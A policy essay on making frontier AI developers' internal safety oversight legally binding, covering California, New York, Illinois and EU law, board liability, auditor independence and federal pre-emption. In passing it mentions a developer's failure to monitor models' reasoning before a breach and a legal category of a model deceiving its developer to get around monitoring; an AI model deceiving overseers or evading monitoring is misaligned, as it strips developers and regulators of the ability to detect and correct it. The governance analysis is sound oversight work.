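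All the current bills lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Attaching a smaller measure to a bill that has to pass may be quicker. Members of both parties are already trying to add limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill. Congress could use the same bill to create an office in the Commerce Department with a duty to collect incident reports. A president would find it harder to veto the whole defence bill over that office than to veto a separate bill creating a new agency.

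## Can the law make internal oversight binding without a new agency?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have made frontier AI developers' own safety rules legally binding without creating a licensing agency. California and Illinois rely on their attorneys general and emergency-management offices, New York on its attorney general and an office inside its financial regulator, and the EU on the European Commission. The American laws, however, leave companies largely free to decide what their safety rules require.

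### What Ayres and Braithwaite proposed

John Braithwaite developed enforced self-regulation while studying drug companies and coal mines. Company inspectors often knew more than government inspectors and could get into more places, but managers could overrule them. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), he and the American legal scholar Ian Ayres described a system meant to keep the inspectors' knowledge and remove the managers' veto:

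1. Each company writes safety rules that suit its own operations.
2. A regulator approves the rules or sends them back as too weak, and public-interest groups can comment.
3. The company pays for an internal compliance group that is independent of the managers it checks.
4. If managers overrule the group, its head must tell the regulator.
5. Government inspectors mainly check whether the compliance group is doing its job.
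6. Breaking the approved rules is an offence.

Regulators would start with persuasion and move up to warnings, fines and finally the loss of a licence if a company kept breaking its rules. Ayres and Braithwaite admitted that approving every company's rules would be expensive, and that compliance staff might stay loyal to their employer.

American state laws on frontier AI require companies to write rules and penalize them for breaking those rules, but don't require approval of the rules or a report when staff are overruled. A reporting duty might have mattered in 2026, when OpenAI executives rejected two employees' warnings about poor monitoring. If those employees had belonged to a compliance group of this kind, its head would have had to report the rejection to a regulator months before the attack on Hugging Face.

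### How a company's promise becomes enforceable

Suppose a developer's safety framework promises to monitor its models' reasoning in every test of an AI agent, monitoring that OpenAI failed to do before the Hugging Face breach. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, would make that promise a legal duty in several steps, according to the statute's text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025).

The developer must publish a framework covering ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the risks of using models internally, and the "internal governance practices" that ensure it follows its own rules. The law doesn't require any particular committee or officer. It also doesn't require the sentence about monitoring, so a cautious lawyer could delete that sentence before publication.

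If the sentence stays in, skipping the monitoring for one test would be a violation even if nothing went wrong. The developer also can't make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance, unless it did so in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time.

The state then needs to find out. Every three months, large developers normally send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must also report "critical safety incidents", but the definition covers only catastrophic harm that has already happened, thefts of model weights or losses of control that kill or injure someone, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. The deception must materially increase catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The Hugging Face breach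 injured nobody and fell far short of $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI could have argued that it owed California no report.

#### Employees who report a violation

Employees may be the state's best source of information. SB 53 forbids retaliation against staff who report a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the public. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. Employees can also report anonymously through an internal channel. The company must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, though a director accused in a report doesn't get to see it. These reports partly fix the weakness of board committees that learn only what executives tell them.

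These protections cover only employees whose job includes managing the risk of critical safety incidents, although California's older whistleblower law protects other staff who report lawbreaking. SB 53 also protects reports only if they go to the attorney general, federal authorities, or certain people inside the company. Reports to outside evaluators and journalists aren't covered, so this part of SB 53 might not have protected the researchers who believe OpenAI dismissed them over their contacts with evaluators.

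#### Audit and penalty

California doesn't require an outside audit, so the attorney general has to learn of a violation some other way. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity.

An early dispute showed how hard it may be to prove that a company broke its own rules. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with high cyberattack capability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods. A company that writes its own rules can leave them ambiguous. A regulator that approved frameworks in advance could have asked OpenAI to clarify the wording.

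California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach apparently relies on other laws, which may offer stronger remedies than SB 53's fines.

### How the laws differ

#### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and a negotiated rewrite on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The final version dropped the third-party audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts and reduced the fines (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

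What remains of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows SB 53, with the important addition of an office inside the Department of Financial Services that can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements. The office could ask for more information about near misses without waiting for the legislature. It can't approve or reject a framework, but it will have staff whose job is to read frameworks. Developers fund the office, which sets each developer's share.

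#### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, copies most of California's definitions and duties. Developers must register from 1 January 2027. A year later, they must have a framework and begin hiring an independent auditor every year. The auditor assesses the company's internal controls and checks whether it has substantially complied with the law's framework and transparency rules and whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority to do their jobs. The check on staff authority is the closest any of the three states comes to examining the independence of an internal oversight body.

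The audit tests compliance rather than safety, so a company that carefully followed a weak framework could pass. Illinois officials may also see less than the auditor does, because the law lets the company redact trade secrets and security details from the copy it gives them.

#### California's two laws on auditors

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on those who audit AI systems. SB 813 provides for independent verification organisations (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). A California State Assembly committee analysis of an earlier version described them as "effectively super-auditors", able to judge whether a system goes beyond minimum compliance. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

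Neither requires a developer to hire anyone. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes SB 813 as a voluntary framework, in effect from 1 January. An early draft offered certified developers a defence in some injury lawsuits, which would have given developers a strong reason to take part. McNerney's summary of the final law mentions no such incentive.

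#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers more models and carries much larger fines. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must test the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show the Commission that it complies in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. xAI accepted only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

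The safety chapter is more specific about internal oversight than any of the state laws. A company must assign responsibility for overseeing risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and giving independent assurance that it's effective. This resembles the three lines of defence used in banking. The company must also give the people in these roles enough authority and resources. It sends the Commission its framework and a report on each model's risks, so officials see them even when they aren't published.

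Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, run its own evaluation of a model, and fine the developer. It can also require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, a power that no U.S. state law gives officials.

| Law | Who is covered? | What internal governance does it demand? | Who enforces it? | Maximum penalty | Known enforcement by early December 2026 |
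|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Models above 10^26 operations; main duties for developers with revenue above $500 million | Published framework, anonymous reporting channel, quarterly reports to directors | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | No known penalty |
| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds | Published framework | Attorney general; an office in the financial regulator handles reports and registration | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Not yet in force |
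| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds | As in California, plus an annual audit from 2028 | Attorney general; the emergency-management agency handles reports and registration | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Main duties not yet in force |
| California SB 813 | Verification organisations and developers that volunteer | None for developers | Government Operations Agency runs the scheme | None for developers that stay out | Not yet in force |
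| California AB 1405 | Registered AI auditors | None for developers; independence rules for auditors | State registry | None for developers that have no audit | None known |
| EU AI Act and code | General-purpose models; extra duties above 10^25 operations | Named responsibility for oversight, management, monitoring and assurance of risks (code) | European Commission | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No known fine |

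A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, so a state fine for a single serious breach matters mostly as a public finding that the company broke its commitments. State fines could add up if a court treated each unmonitored test as a separate violation, but the statutes don't specify how to count violations. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $600 million, or 11 days' revenue.

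### Can shareholders sue directors who ignore safety?

Corporate law gives directors another reason to monitor legal compliance. Delaware courts have held since the *Caremark* decision of 1996 that directors must make a good-faith effort to learn whether their company is breaking the law. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the state's supreme court held that directors breach their duty of loyalty if they set up no reporting system, or if they have one and consciously ignore its reports. Because the breach is one of loyalty, a company's charter can't excuse the directors from paying damages.

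For two decades these claims almost always failed. But in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the court let one go ahead against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no committee on food safety and no regular time to discuss it, and managers hadn't passed on reports of contamination. The court held that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold only ice cream. In 2021 a judge used similar reasoning to let shareholders sue Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX. The case settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid to Boeing itself.

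A court could easily treat the control of dangerous models as mission critical for Anthropic or OpenAI. But both already have a board committee on safety, and a committee that meets and reads its reports will usually satisfy the duty of oversight, even if it makes a bad decision. Shareholders have to show bad faith, which is much worse than poor judgement. The claim also belongs to the company, so any damages go to the company rather than to the people its model hurt. Shareholders of SpaceX, which owns xAI, can't rely on this Delaware claim because SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024.

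*Caremark* also deals mainly with lawbreaking. In 2009 a Delaware judge dismissed a claim that Citigroup's directors had ignored the danger of subprime mortgages, because directors are supposed to take business risks. Before 2026, a board that approved a dangerous model in the United States might have been taking only a business risk. Under SB 53, a board that knowingly lets the company ignore its framework is now letting it break the law. The quarterly whistleblower reports would help prove what the directors knew. SB 53 and *Caremark* therefore reinforce each other, although no court has yet applied *Caremark* to a frontier safety framework.

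### Can an auditor be independent if the company pays?

Illinois lets a developer choose and pay its own auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor gets all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the premises and can restrict note-taking.

These rules prevent crude bribery, but the auditor still wants next year's contract. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the work for five more years if its reports are lenient. A damning report could cost it $10 million. A dishonestly lenient report has, say, a 10 per cent chance of being exposed, which would cost the auditor $30 million in lost business elsewhere. The expected cost of leniency is then $3 million, well below the $10 million at risk from a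 damning report, so the auditor has a financial incentive to be lenient.

Under AB 1405, a registered auditor can't seek or accept a job with the company during the audit, and can't take on an audit if a business relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, according to CalMatters. Accenture, which Anthropic chose as an evaluator while the two ran a joint business group, might fail the second test. It might also violate the Illinois rule, depending on whether a court counts a commercial partnership as a "financial interest".

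Financial auditing has had the same problem for much longer. After Enron's collapse, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which gave a listed company's independent directors, rather than its managers, the job of hiring the auditor. It also banned auditors from selling many consulting services to the companies they audit and set up a board to inspect auditors. AI law could adopt all three measures, but the audited company would still pay its auditor.

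#### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should pay auditors comes from Gujarat, in western India, where large polluters have to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. Ordinarily, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013).

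Researchers divided 473 factories at random into two groups for two years. One group kept the ordinary audit system. In the other, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements soon after the auditors' visits. In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

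The ordinary auditors' errors nearly always favoured their customers. They reported that only 7 per cent of factories broke the limit for airborne particles, when 59 per cent did. Many of their readings fell suspiciously just below the legal limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest only under the new one, so the difference came from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

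The factories responded by cutting their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, which is fairly small compared with the normal variation between factories. The worst polluters made most of the cuts. They had reason to worry about an honest report because the regulator could close them down.

Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so their results don't show how much random assignment would achieve without repeat measurements or central payment. But the study is unusually strong evidence that letting a company pay its auditor directly can corrupt an audit, even when the law requires the audit and a regulator reads it.

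#### Applying it to AI auditors

Illinois and New York already charge large developers a share of the cost of administering their laws. Illinois could collect audit fees the same way and let its agency assign the auditors. In the example above, the auditor would no longer lose $10 million by writing a damning report, because the company would have no say in whether the auditor got more work. The $3 million expected cost of dishonesty would then be enough to keep the auditor honest.

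Repeat checks would be harder than in Gujarat, where an engineer can measure the same chimney twice, because an AI developer may replace a model within weeks. The law would have to require companies to keep the tested version, the test settings and the logs, so that a second team could repeat a sample of the first team's work. Many audit questions also can't be settled by measurement. For example, two honest auditors could disagree about whether a head of safety has enough authority.

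Only a handful of organisations can test frontier models well, and some have worked for the companies they would audit, so an agency might have to rule out several candidates before drawing one at random. Drawing from a small pool is still better than letting the company choose, and guaranteed work might persuade more organisations to train auditors.

Finally, Gujarat's regulator could act on what the auditors found. An honest audit of an AI company in 2028 would go to an attorney general who can ask for a fine of less than 90 minutes of a large developer's revenue. The company may fear publication of the audit more than the fine.

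### Licensed private regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, would give private organisations a bigger job than auditing. It develops a proposal the two first made in 2019, before Clark co-founded Anthropic. Government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of a certain kind of accident, and license private regulators to write detailed rules and check compliance. Every developer would have to buy the services of one of these regulators. The regulators would compete to find cheaper ways of reaching the required outcomes, and government would withdraw the licence of any that failed to reach them.

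Hadfield and Clark's proposal would let rules change faster than legislation, and private regulators could pay higher salaries than government can. Unlike SB 813, it wouldn't let developers opt out. But developers would still choose who checks them, as they would under Fathom's plan for licensed verifiers and as factories did in Gujarat's ordinary system. The proposal relies on government to catch lenient regulators by watching outcomes, which is difficult without an agreed measure of AI safety.

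How government pays the regulators also matters. Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han built a mathematical model of such a market in 2023 and found that rewarding regulators only for catching unsafe companies can backfire. Companies learn how hard the regulators are looking and behave just well enough to avoid being caught, so the regulators earn little and stop improving their methods. Paying regulators unless they had missed something they should have caught worked better in the model. Someone in government would have to re-examine a sample of AI models to know what the regulators had missed. Random assignment could also be combined with Hadfield and Clark's licences, though it would sacrifice much of the competition they want.

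### Will federal law override the states?

Congress can displace state law, or "pre-empt" it, in two main ways. It can set a "floor", a minimum standard that states may exceed, or a "ceiling" that they may not. The dispute over AI is mostly about whether Congress should impose a ceiling, and whether it should do so before it has any federal rules to replace the state laws.

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senators tried to save the plan by tying it to federal money for broadband, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Republican leaders tried to add it to the annual defence bill that autumn and failed.

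President Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December 2025. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome laws that could cost a state some of its broadband money. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so the states kept regulating AI. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national law that would override many state AI laws. Illinois still passed SB 315 despite strong opposition from the administration (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

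#### How bad is the patchwork?

Supporters of pre-emption say that 50 sets of rules would burden developers and let one large state set the rules for the whole country. The second complaint has some force. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that each of the three laws covers any developer whose models people in that state can use, which means practically every major developer in the world. But the Supreme Court held in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) that a state may regulate goods sold within its borders even if this changes how producers elsewhere operate, so a challenge on that ground alone would be difficult.

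The complaint about conflicting rules is weaker for frontier safety. The three states use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue and the same definition of catastrophic risk. New York amended its law partly to match California's (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*). California gives developers 15 days to report most critical incidents and the other two states give 72 hours, but a company that reports these incidents within 72 hours meets all three deadlines. One framework and one audit could also satisfy all three states. The burden would grow if more states passed conflicting laws.

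The states have prepared for a federal law. All three let officials accept compliance with federal incident-reporting rules in place of their own if the federal rules are at least equivalent. Illinois would accept federal compliance for its whole law, but only if the federal rules also required equivalent independent audits.

#### The position in December 2026

Lawmakers had still not agreed on pre-emption when AP reported on 4 December. Representative Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. Most of the industry wants federal law to override the stricter ones too, so Democrats could offer that in exchange for strict federal rules. Nat Purser, who supports mandatory audits, told AP that the new state laws were putting pressure on Congress and that she now saw real potential for a deal.

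The November elections make a simple ban on state laws less likely. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, will join the House in January and wants federal rules with independently verified safety standards, according to Crowell & Moring. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats also took full control of six more state governments and won attorney-general offices in five more states, including Texas and Ohio. These governments and attorneys general could pass or enforce more such laws while Congress negotiates.

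If Congress sets a ceiling on state AI rules in 2027 without requiring audits, it could override Illinois's audit requirement for frontier developers, the only one in the country, before anyone has carried out an audit.
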